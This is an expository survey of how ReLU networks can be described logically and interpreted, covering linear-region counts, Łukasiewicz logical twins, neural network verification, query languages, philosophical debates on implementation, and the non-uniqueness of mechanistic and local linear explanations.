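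A network can have many regions, but each is fairly simple on average. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all choices of weights, a region of a network with d inputs has on average at most 2d faces, whatever the network's width and depth. A region's logical description joins one condition per unit with "and", but only the conditions that form a face are needed. With five inputs and 64 units, that is at most ten conditions on average instead of 64. Regions containing training data, whose descriptions matter most, tended to have more faces than average, so their descriptions are often somewhat longer.

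Neighbouring regions can also have nearly the same formula. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks that found many of their regions redundant in this way. Merging them would shorten a decision structure considerably, but it would no longer be exact.

### Why counting regions is hard

Even computing the size of a translation can be infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. Problems in the class #P ask how many solutions exist. Most researchers believe that no algorithm can solve the hardest of them in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The formula above directly gives the number of activation regions for hyperplanes in general position, so the difficulty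 comes from weights that put the hyperplanes in other arrangements.

Deciding whether a network's function has more than one linear region is already NP-hard with two hidden layers. This holds for the four definitions of a region based on the function, but the question is easy under the two based on activation patterns. The proof encodes a propositional formula in a network. For (¬x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂), the first layer has a unit for each of the two parts joined by "and", and each unit is positive if its part is false. The unit for x₁ ∨ x₂ is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when both variables are 0 and 0 when either is 1. Other units penalise inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A final unit subtracts all these values from a small constant, so it is positive only near valuations that satisfy the whole formula. If no valuation does, the network outputs 0 everywhere and has a single linear region.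 A fast test for a second region would therefore also be a fast test for propositional satisfiability.

Estimating the number of linear regions even to within a factor of 2ⁿ is NP-hard for networks with three or more hidden layers and n inputs. Stargalla and colleagues have not shown this for activation regions. All of these results concern the worst case, so faster methods may be worth looking for in trained networks, which seem to have fewer regions.

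Their proof is also relevant to comparing networks. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers it is coNP-complete, as hard as showing that a propositional formula has no satisfying valuation. Schlüter and colleagues' check takes quadratic time once the decision structures exist, so in hard cases the time goes into building them.

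### Naming intermediate values

Preto and Finger avoid the exponential growth by not listing regions. They construct a "logical twin", a set of formulas in Łukasiewicz logic that reproduces a network's computation. The network must have inputs from 0 to 1 and an output clipped to the same range.

Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm produces one long formula, replacing every reference to an earlier unit with a copy of that unit's formula. Preto and Finger instead use representation modulo satisfiability, which pairs a short formula φ with a set Φ of side conditions. These are formulas that must have the truth value 1, and they can contain additional variables. The pair represents a function f if, for every input x, at least one choice of values for the additional variables satisfies all the side conditions, and every such choice gives φ the value f(x).

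It allows plain Łukasiewicz logic to express fractions. A condition A ↔ B has the value 1 only if A and B are equal, and A → B has the value 1 only if A is at most B. To represent x/3, one of Preto and Finger's examples uses two extra variables, Z and C, and three side conditions:

- C ↔ ¬(C ⊕ C) forces C to be 1/3.
- (Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z) ↔ X makes three times Z, clipped at 1, equal to X.
- Z → C keeps Z from exceeding 1/3, which the clipping would otherwise allow when X is 1.

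The formula φ is then just Z.

Network A also has a short twin of this kind. Let H₁, H₂ and H₃ stand for the outputs of its units, and let C now stand for ½:

- C ↔ ¬C
- H₁ ↔ (X ⊙ ¬Y)
- H₂ ↔ (Y ⊙ ¬X)
- H₃ ↔ ((H₁ ⊕ H₂) ⊙ C)

The formula φ is H₃. On the input (0.9, 0.2), the side conditions force H₁ to be 0.7, H₂ to be 0 and H₃ to be 0.2, as in the network.

The savings become large in deeper networks. Without names, ten repetitions of the hat function in the sawtooth example give a formula of length 4¹⁰, or about a million. If each intermediate result has a name, a repetition adds only one condition,

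$$X_{k+1} \leftrightarrow \bigl((X_k \oplus X_k) \odot \neg(X_k \odot X_k)\bigr),$$

with five variable occurrences. Ten repetitions then need 50. Names also help with large weights. Instead of joining 100 copies of X with ⊕, we can name X, 2X, 4X and so on up to 64X, each as the previous one added to itself, and then join 64X, 32X and 4X.

### Three constructions compared

Preto and Finger compare three ways to build a twin. The first lists a network's regions and their affine functions and writes the whole function as a maximum of minimums. For network A, this comes to

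$$\max(0,\; x - y - 0.5,\; y - x - 0.5).$$

The method goes through every combination of states of the hidden units, so its running time grows exponentially with their number. It also requires that, for any two regions i and j, one of the network's affine functions is at most i's function throughout region i and at least j's function throughout region j. Without this condition, the maximum of minimums can be wrong.

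The second construction adapts Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm. It still replaces each ReLU unit with several clipped units, but names their outputs instead of substituting formulas. The number of clipped units can itself grow exponentially, because each extra unit adds an input to the next layer and can raise the largest values there.

In the third construction, which Preto and Finger call PolyTwin, each ReLU unit becomes a single clipped unit, so the number of units stays the same. The method finds an upper bound M on the unit's output, divides the unit's weights and bias by M, and multiplies its outgoing weights by M. For instance, a unit whose output can reach 4/3 now reaches at most 1, and the larger outgoing weights cancel the scaling. Preto and Finger prove that both the size of the twin and the time to build it are polynomial in the size of the network.

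Preto and Finger tested all three methods on 700 random networks with five hidden layers and between one and seven units per layer. The second construction was much faster than the first but produced longer formulas. PolyTwin was faster than the second and produced shorter formulas. The condition on pairs of regions failed in three of the 700 networks. They also ran PolyTwin alone on networks with ten hidden layers of up to 50 units. For the largest, with 500 hidden units, it took at most five seconds on average. These networks had random weights, but the polynomial bound also applies to trained networks.

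Size alone therefore does not rule out an exact logical description. But the compact description has the same structure as the network, with a variable for each unit's output and conditions that connect these variables just as the weights connect the units. This translation makes the network accessible to logical methods but doesn't reorganise it into anything simpler. Preto and Finger suggest that the larger descriptions based on regions might support other kinds of interpretation because they differ from the original architecture.

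### Short descriptions and hard questions

Evaluating a twin on one input is easy, since the conditions determine each layer's values from those of the previous layer. Finding out whether any input makes the output exceed, say, 0.9 is harder, because this is a satisfiability problem, and satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete. The five seconds in Preto and Finger's experiment include only the time to write the formulas, not the time to answer questions about them.

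A different notation probably can't avoid this difficulty entirely. If a method could turn every network, in polynomial time, into a description that always made such questions easy, applying it to the networks that Stargalla and colleagues build from propositional formulas would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Decision structures make these questions easy but can be exponentially large. Logical twins are compact, but a solver still has to do the search.

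Researchers in neural network verification have used compact descriptions for years. They describe a network in real arithmetic, using the either-or formula given earlier for each ReLU unit, so the length grows only in proportion to the number of weights. To prove a property, a solver searches for an input that violates it. Reluplex, an early solver of this kind that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It considered the two states of a unit separately only when necessary.

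In network A, we can use the same idea to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. Both h1 and h2 are at most 1, but this only shows that h3 is at most 1.5. To get the tighter bound, we split on the state of h1. If h1 is on, then x > y, so h2 is 0 and h3 is at most 0.5. If h1 is off, its value is 0 and h3 is again at most 0.5. The proof needs two cases, although the network has four proper activation regions. In larger networks, good bounds can determine the states of many units at once and so cover huge numbers of regions together.

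*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on thirteen current tools, of which α,β-CROWN came first. It uses graphics processors to calculate bounds quickly and combines this with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that the bounds settle. The competition still includes the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Reluplex was tested, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Tools can handle networks this large because a typical question concerns a small neighbourhood of one input, where many units cannot change state. Nolte and colleagues restricted TADS in the same way because they consider a full explanation of even a medium-sized network infeasible.

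The competition also showed that "exact" has a limit, because logical descriptions use real numbers while a computer runs a network with rounded ones. In earlier years, one tool could correctly prove a property and another could still have a counterexample accepted that violated it only within the permitted rounding error. Starting this year, a counterexample overrides another tool's proof only if it meets the specification's conditions for a counterexample without any tolerance when the organisers run the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so the result can depend on the software for inputs very close to a boundary.

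### Querying a network like a database

A verification tool answers one type of question, while a database accepts any question that its query language can express. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, study two such languages for networks. The first treats the network as a black box, a function F, and uses first-order logic over the real numbers. In this language, we can state that network A outputs 0 whenever x and y differ by at most 0.5:

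$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\bigl(|x-y| \le 0.5 \;\rightarrow\; F(x,y)=0\bigr).$$

The propositional theory of network A cannot express this.

The second language is white-box and based on SQL, the standard database language. It stores the network as a table of units, weights and biases. Its queries can range over units and add up quantities, but cannot range over all real numbers. One query returns the units that could be removed without changing the output on a given input by more than ε. For network A on (0.9, 0.2), the answer includes h2 but not h1.

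Grohe and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs and the depth are fixed in advance, the white-box language can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, including the statement about all x and y. The proof divides the input space into finitely many cells and identifies each by a few units whose boundaries define it. The white-box language can also express some queries that the black-box language cannot. With one input, for example, it can test whether the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero by adding up the areas under the linear pieces. Grohe and colleagues prove that no black-box query can do this.

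The result requires a known depth because the white-box language cannot repeat a step an arbitrary number of times. A query has a fixed length, so it can follow the computation through only a limited number of layers. Without a known depth, the language cannot even express whether F(0) = 0.

The time to answer any fixed white-box query is polynomial in the size of the network. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the number of inputs is also fixed, and the number of regions then grows only polynomially with the number of units. As before, though, the exponent can depend on the number of inputs. According to Stargalla and colleagues, recent results make it unlikely that any method for counting linear regions could avoid this dependence for networks with two or more hidden layers.

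### Checking a description and following it

Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a useful standard for whether people can understand a description. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation for a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton adds that this depends on the model's size as well as its type, so a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

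Lipton also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the work needed for one prediction. Schlüter's census tree for men has 81,803 nodes, too many for a person to take in, but a single prediction follows one path of at most 40 tests, which a person could work through slowly. A polynomial-size twin is small enough for a machine to store and check, but following it by hand for even one input means doing essentially all of the network's arithmetic, which involves more than 20,000 multiplications for 500 units in ten layers. Network A is simulatable in every form, including its original one.

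A solver can still use a description that nobody can follow and return an answer that people can check. If it finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If it reports that none exists, the proof may have thousands of cases, so people have to trust the solver or use a second program to check a certificate of its proof.

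## Whether the logic belongs to the network or to the description

The two tests in the smallest decision structure for network A, x − y > 0.5 and y − x > 0.5, are not the conditions of h1 and h2. They are a closer match for a different network, which we can call network B:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x-0.5).$$

Network B has a single hidden layer with two units, one for each test, and each unit is on exactly when its test succeeds. It gives the same output as network A on every input. An exact description of network A can therefore have the structure of network B, so exactness alone doesn't show that the logic in a description belongs to the network. The logic may come from how someone chose to write the function.

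### What the bare algebra records

Villani and McBurney locate a network's internal logic in a Boolean algebra, so it matters how much information about the network this algebra contains. Call an element an atom if it is not "false" and no other element lies strictly between it and "false". In network A's algebra, the atoms are the five activation patterns that occur. The number of atoms completely determines the structure of a finite Boolean algebra, as four steps show:

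1. Every element except "false" has an atom below it or is one itself. If an element is not an atom, a smaller one lies between it and "false", and in a finite algebra this descent has to stop.
2. Every element a is the "or" of the atoms below it. Let b be the "or" of those atoms. If a and b were different, a ∧ ¬b would not be "false", so some atom would lie below it. That atom would lie below a, and so below b, but also below ¬b, which is impossible.
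3. Different sets of atoms have different "ors", because the "and" of two different atoms is "false". The elements therefore correspond one to one to the sets of atoms, and an algebra with n atoms has 2ⁿ elements.
4. Under this correspondence, "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and complement. If a second algebra also has n atoms, any pairing of the atoms extends to a pairing of all the elements that preserves these operations.

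A pairing of this kind is an isomorphism, so the two algebras have the same structure. Up to isomorphism, a network's algebra is therefore determined entirely by the number of non-empty activation regions. This number depends on which regions we choose to count. If we count only network A's four full-dimensional regions, its algebra has 16 elements instead of 32.

Network A's algebra has 5! = 120 isomorphisms to itself. One of them exchanges the pattern 000, which occurs only on the diagonal, with the pattern 101, which occurs in a whole triangle. This isomorphism maps "h3 is on" to "the input is on the diagonal or in the triangle at (0, 1)", so the algebra alone does not distinguish the first statement, which describes a unit, from the second, which corresponds to no unit.

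It is also not specific to neural networks. An exam with four pass marks divides the possible scores into five grades, and the four tests of whether a score is above each mark generate an algebra isomorphic to network A's. Training also doesn't have to change the algebra. For almost every choice of weights, three first-layer units with two inputs divide the plane into seven regions, so a network with only these three hidden units has an algebra of 2⁷ = 128 elements over the whole plane, both at random initialization and after training.

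The corollary describes the algebra as the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of a theory, but this adds no further requirement, because every Boolean algebra is one. Given any Boolean algebra, we introduce a variable qₐ for each element a and adopt these axioms for all elements a and b:

$$q_{a\wedge b}\leftrightarrow(q_a\wedge q_b),\qquad q_{\neg a}\leftrightarrow\neg q_a.$$

The axioms make every compound formula equivalent to a single variable, but they don't make the variables for different elements equivalent. If a and b are different elements of a finite algebra, some atom lies below one of them but not the other. The valuation that makes a variable true exactly when this atom lies below its element satisfies every axiom, but gives the variables for a and b different truth values. For infinite algebras, the same argument works with ultrafilters in place of atoms. The theory's Lindenbaum–Tarski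 algebra is therefore isomorphic to the original algebra, so the exam has an internal logic in the corollary's sense, just as a trained network does.

### Different networks, different algebras

In network B, both units are off in the band where |x − y| is at most 0.5, and exactly one is on in each corner triangle. This gives three regions, so the algebra has eight elements, compared with 32 for network A.

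Conversely, different functions can share an algebra, as network A and its doubled version do. Even changing the output weight to −1 or 0 leaves network A's algebra unchanged. Now add an idle unit, ReLU(x − 0.5), with no connection to the output. It splits the diagonal and each half of the band in two but leaves the triangles whole, making eight regions.

| Network | Output | Non-empty regions | Elements of the algebra |
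|---|---|---|---|
| A | as before | 5 | 32 |
| B | same as A | 3 | 8 |
| A with an idle unit | same as A | 8 | 256 |
| A with output weight −1 | A's output with the sign reversed | 5 | 32 |
| A with output weight 0 | 0 everywhere | 5 | 32 |

Every set in network B's algebra is also in network A's, because each of B's regions is a union of A's regions. Any ReLU network that computes this function must separate the band and the two triangles from one another, apart from points on the boundaries, because the network is affine on each of its regions and the function has a different formula on each of these three pieces. The function therefore determines the eight-element algebra, and every network that computes the function shares it, up to boundary points.

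The extra elements in the other algebras come from how each network is built, but only some of them reflect how the output is computed. The distinction between the two sides of the diagonal is relevant in network A, because h1 produces the output on one side and h2 on the other, but the distinction that the idle unit adds plays no part in the computation.

Łukasiewicz logic does record the output, but it does not determine which network a formula belongs to. If we double both outputs to remove the fractions, then by Zhang and Bölcskei's identification theorem we can use the axioms to turn A's formula into B's. The two formulas are therefore equivalent in the logic, and any difference between the networks must appear in how the formulas are written.

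### Labels and leaves

A defender of the corollary can reply that nobody was interested in the algebra alone. Villani and McBurney give each unit a variable tied to a half-space condition, and their tree has a linear model at each leaf. On this view, the content is in the conditions and the leaves, and the algebra is only the rules for combining them.

This answers the objection about isomorphism. "The score is above 60" and "x − y > 0" are different conditions even if the algebras around them have the same structure. Reversing the sign of network A's output weight changes the leaves, and networks A and B have different conditions. Once we fix a convention for preactivations of exactly zero, the network also determines all the labels, so an interpreter has little room to choose a convenient reading.

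The drawback is that all the content now comes from the weights. Someone who had the list of regions and their affine functions would know everything in the labelled version, even if they had never heard of Boolean algebras. The algebra is useful for reasoning about the conditions, but we learn nothing about this particular network by discovering that they form a Boolean algebra.

The labels also treat the idle unit's condition the same way as h1's. The leaves don't show the difference, because they give only the total result. Both networks have the leaf x − y − 0.5 in the lower triangle, although network A subtracts 0.5 after combining h1 and h2, and network B subtracts it in each hidden unit.

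The interchange intervention that raised network A's output to 1 reveals this difference. It ran the network on the input (0.9, 0.2) but replaced h2 with its value from (0.1, 0.9). In network B, the same replacement leaves the first unit at 0.2 and raises the second to 0.3, so the output is only 0.5. No ordinary input could have distinguished the two networks.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

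Philosophers had a similar dispute about grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological reflections on current linguistic theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule accurately describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if it is one of the behaviour's causes, and Quine held that the person must also know the rule and be able to state it.

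Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The pupils end up speaking alike, and what they say fits both grammars, but they are guided only by the grammar they learned. Native speakers' English also fits both grammars, though in this strict sense they aren't guided by either.

Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers can follow rules they cannot state, so that one of two equivalent grammars may be the one they really use. Quine asked what evidence could favour one grammar when both predict the same sentences. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky answered this criticism. King disagrees and favours Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules speakers use to process them.

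The rule "answer yes if x − y > 0.5 or y − x > 0.5" fits both networks. Neither network can state the rule, so it guides neither in Quine's strict sense. In a weaker, causal sense, it describes how network B works, because each test corresponds to a unit on which the output depends, but it describes only the results of network A. In Devitt's terms, exact translations guarantee the equivalent of structure rules, while circuit researchers are looking for processing rules.

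Quine's demand for evidence that a rule guides behavior is easier to meet for networks than for speakers, because researchers can change a network's internal states and observe the output. But they must first decide which internal states count as the steps of the rule, and if they can choose freely enough, almost any rule can appear to guide the network.

### When a system implements a computation

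Hilary Putnam based a general argument about physical systems on this freedom. As Shagrir recounts, Putnam claimed in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

Suppose an automaton alternates between states P and Q for seven steps. Over the same period, a rock passes through seven physical states, s₁ to s₇, which all differ slightly because a rock never returns to exactly the same condition. If we define P as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and Q as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, P, Q and P, just like the automaton. Other definitions would match the rock to a different automaton.

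In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did, but an implementation should also make the right transitions from states that happened not to occur. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the stricter standard Chalmers proposed. The automaton's state has several components, each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must match the automaton's rules.

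Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which any open system implements, over a limited time, the series of states an automaton goes through on one particular input. Shagrir argued that even the stricter theories allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. Ruling out arbitrary mappings therefore does not guarantee a unique answer to the question of which automaton a system implements.

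The propositional reading of a ReLU network is less arbitrary than the mapping in Putnam's rock example, because it reads every unit in the same way on all possible inputs and nobody can adjust it to get a desired result. But the theory is derived from the network's own patterns, so the network always satisfies it, as with semantic encodings. In mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, a researcher's proposed algorithm can fail the test, but the search for a mapping may give it too many chances to pass.

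### Many explanations of one XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, using inputs of 0 and 1 with random noise. The network was small enough that they could examine every possible circuit.

A search of the network found 85 circuits, parts that compute XOR on their own. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates so that every gate's value follows from the gates before it, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. One circuit could thus support hundreds of different accounts of its intermediate steps.

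They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different logical formulas for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the formulas' intermediate values. Both formulas reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and they fitted the network in 159 ways in total. More generally, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given pair of causal models is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

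Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and found more explanations as they increased each hidden layer from two units to five. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Part of the reason is probably that a logic gate has so little behaviour to explain. A gate with two inputs has only four input combinations, so a circuit passes if it is right near those four points. When one network had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Richer behaviour may therefore rule out many explanations but still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers,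 which had only three units each before the output, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may serve equally well if the goal is to predict or control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions from different starting points. But incompatible explanations are a problem if the goal is to say which steps the network takes. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different one.

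### Any algorithm in almost any network

The explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted used fairly simple mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. Distributed alignment search normally recodes a layer's activations with a rotation or another linear mapping. If any invertible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

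- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Each layer's activations still determine which input the network received.
- In each layer, there are activations that lead to every possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. Its conditions suggest that it holds because the mapping can, in effect, run the algorithm. Since the activations determine the input, the mapping can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm and store it in a separate coordinate. When a researcher changes this coordinate, the inverse mapping can produce activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer.

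Network A shows that the condition on activations rules out some algorithms. The inputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) both give h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0. No mapping of these two units can recover x, so an algorithm that stores x at this stage and compares it with y later is not an abstraction of the network. Sutter and colleagues prove, however, that transformers with random weights almost surely preserve the input if we ignore rounding.

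Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be learned. In one test, a small three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. With a linear mapping, the accuracy of the obvious algorithm dropped considerably in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables were no longer there. With a neural network as the mapping, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights, although guessing would be right about half the time. An algorithm that stores the first object in the first pair stayed near 50% with every type of mapping, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the mappings they trained.

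Their other main test used language models. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. The Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet the non-linear mapping reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before any training, so in this case a perfect score cannot be evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

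Sutter and colleagues tracked the results for the largest model during training. The model began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Simpler mappings succeeded only later, and the linear mapping's score roughly followed the model's own performance. This makes the linear result look more informative, but they say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The dilemma in their title arises because restricting mappings to linear ones could also hide variables that a network represents in some other way.

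In a further experiment, the complex mappings had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train them. A mapping that worked out the order of names in general should have coped with new ones. Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, because it guarantees that a mapping exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. However, their other learned mappings did generalise to unseen test examples, so ordinary test data do not always expose the problem.

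### Prediction as a further test

Geiger and colleagues accept this result as a modern version of Putnam's argument but keep their broad definition of implementation. Even a complicated mapping gives researchers a way to control the network, and Geiger and colleagues regard this as a real causal fact, though they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation.

One example is an alternative circuit for the same task with two pairs of objects. The usual algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (b₁) and whether the second pair matches (b₂), then checks whether b₁ and b₂ are equal. The alternative circuit computes d₁, which is the same as b₁, and d₂, the final answer computed directly from all four objects. Since b₂ is true exactly when d₁ and d₂ are equal, an invertible recoding turns the alternative circuit into the usual algorithm. But changing b₁ in the recoded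 version means replacing the rule that computes d₂, which is much more drastic than changing a stored value.

We may hesitate to say that this circuit compares the second pair because that explanation may not predict what happens in new situations. If a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces really uses the general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. In language models, there is evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how a model handles altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

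The same standard separates networks A and B. Suppose further training changes a single bias from −0.5 to −0.3. In network A, the bias belongs to h3, so both triangles grow, while in network B it belongs to one of the two hidden units, so only one triangle grows. The two descriptions are equally accurate on the original inputs, but "subtract 0.5 from the distance between x and y" predicts the change in network A, and "two separate tests" predicts the change in network B.

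Such checks are still needed when the search is restricted to linear mappings. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear mapping can connect two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like a single feature. They start with a language model in which a direction n controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then imagine an extra unit g that records the subject's gender but, like the idle unit in network A, has no outgoing connections.

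For example, suppose g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and n is −0.5 for both, since both are singular. A linear mapping replaces g and n with g + n and g − n. These are −1.5 and −0.5 for the man, and 0.5 and 1.5 for the woman. If we give the man's sentence the woman's sum but keep its own difference, converting back gives g = 0 and n = 0.5. Because n is now positive, the model chooses a plural verb. The intervention makes it look as if gender controls the number of the verb, although g has no effect on the model's output.

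Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a feature of this kind in an existing model, Pythia-1B, without adding a unit. They used a rotation followed by a linear mapping of just two coordinates. They also examined a more plausible feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 in the addition of two-digit numbers. Since 18 + 11 has no carry, substituting its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping appeared to succeed.

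Two further checks suggested that this feature was also spurious. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, the two directions could line up. Removing both of the carry feature's dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.

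Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not use these dimensions. The drop also does not show that the model lacks a variable for the carry, because the model may represent it non-linearly.

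## Whether half-space conditions carry meaning

Suppose x and y in network A are two people's test scores, scaled from 0 to 1. The condition x − y > 0.5 then has an obvious meaning: the first person did better by more than half the scale. Now suppose that x and y are weighted sums of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If I is the list of pixel values and u and v are the two lists of weights, the condition becomes

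$$(u - v)\cdot I > 0.5.$$

The axioms of network A's theory still hold. But a proof built from these conditions, though exact, explains little about the image unless someone can say what u and v respond to.

Weighted sums of pixels are hard to interpret because a change in one pixel can make up for a change in another. Brightening a pixel with weight 0.1 by 0.2 has the same effect as brightening one with weight 0.02 by 1, so the images that satisfy a condition may have no visible shape in common. Some sets of weights are readable, such as those that are positive along a curve and negative on both sides of it.

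Deeper units also vary in how readable they are. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had understood its curve detectors well enough to rebuild them by hand with little loss of performance, but another unit responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Villani and McBurney count any part of the input space that a layer separates as a "concept", even one that mixes noses and poles.

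### Unwrapping a network into local linear models

A whole region might be easier to interpret than a single condition, because it comes with a formula for the output. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses that formula to give every input in a region the same explanation.

Sudjianto and colleagues call their version of this "unwrapping". Their software, Aletheia, lists each region that contains training examples, with its affine formula and number of examples. If a region contains enough examples, an analyst can check whether its formula fits the data and whether the coefficients make sense.

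Most regions contained few training examples. On credit data from the company FICO, with 35 inputs, about 7,900 training examples occupied 7,423 regions. Of these regions, 98.2% contained a single example or examples of only one class. The share was 84.9% for artificial points on two circles and 52.9% for Boston house prices. The largest region in the circles data held only 62 of 1,600 points. The formula for a region with few examples still describes exactly what the network computes there, but it is weak evidence of any pattern in the data.

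Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merge regions:

1. Link each region to its nearest neighbours, using the average of its training examples as its location.
2. Group linked regions that have similar coefficients and constants.
3. Add any group with few examples, such as fewer than 30, to the nearest larger group.
4. Fit a new linear model to the data in each group.

The results are AUC scores, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the main example, the thousands of regions for the FICO data merged into one, leaving an ordinary logistic regression. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models averaged 1.55 groups and an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the networks, so the region boundaries had contributed almost nothing to prediction. On the circles data, where the correct boundary is curved, merging into about nine groups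 lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

A study of home loans shows how readable the result can be. The network had 55 named inputs and two layers of five units, and its 62 regions merged into three groups:

| Share of loans | Share that defaulted | Most important inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 46% | credit score and size of the loan relative to the house's value |
| 11% | 90% | whether the borrower was already behind on payments |
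| 3% | 15% | whether the loan dated from before the financial crisis |

A lender can compare these models with what is already known about borrowers. The merged version predicted defaults slightly better than the network (an AUC of 0.839 versus 0.832). However, this score measures agreement with what borrowers did, and the last step of the merging fits new models to the same kind of data. The three models may therefore describe borrowers well without accurately describing the network.

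### Tracing individual decisions with Re3

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), which uses an input's activation pattern to derive only the network's own formula for that input. If the formula gives feature xⱼ the coefficient aⱼ, that feature contributes aⱼxⱼ to the score. Re3 also converts these contributions into effects on the predicted probability.

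Re3 was tested on five tasks with named inputs: identifying iris species, identifying wheat varieties, telling standing from walking using a phone's sensors, predicting diabetes from a health survey, and detecting spam. The networks had one to three hidden layers and at most 28 hidden units. Because Re3 is an exact method, it reproduced every prediction, as expected.

On the iris data, petal width had the largest average effect, followed by petal length. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input, gave broadly similar results. In the network with two hidden layers, nine of the ten test flowers in the largest region were *Iris virginica*, and the region's formula relied mainly on the petal measurements. This description is meaningful, but it is based on very few flowers.

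Barua and colleagues also found that many hidden units stayed off for any given input, and that a few of the active ones contributed most of the output. In the smallest iris network, all eight units could be on, but one or two usually contributed the most. Contributions were even more concentrated in deeper networks. For one *virginica* flower, three first-layer units fed a single second-layer unit, which produced most of the score for that species. Knowing how much each unit contributes can suggest which ones to examine or remove, but someone still has to work out what each unit responds to.

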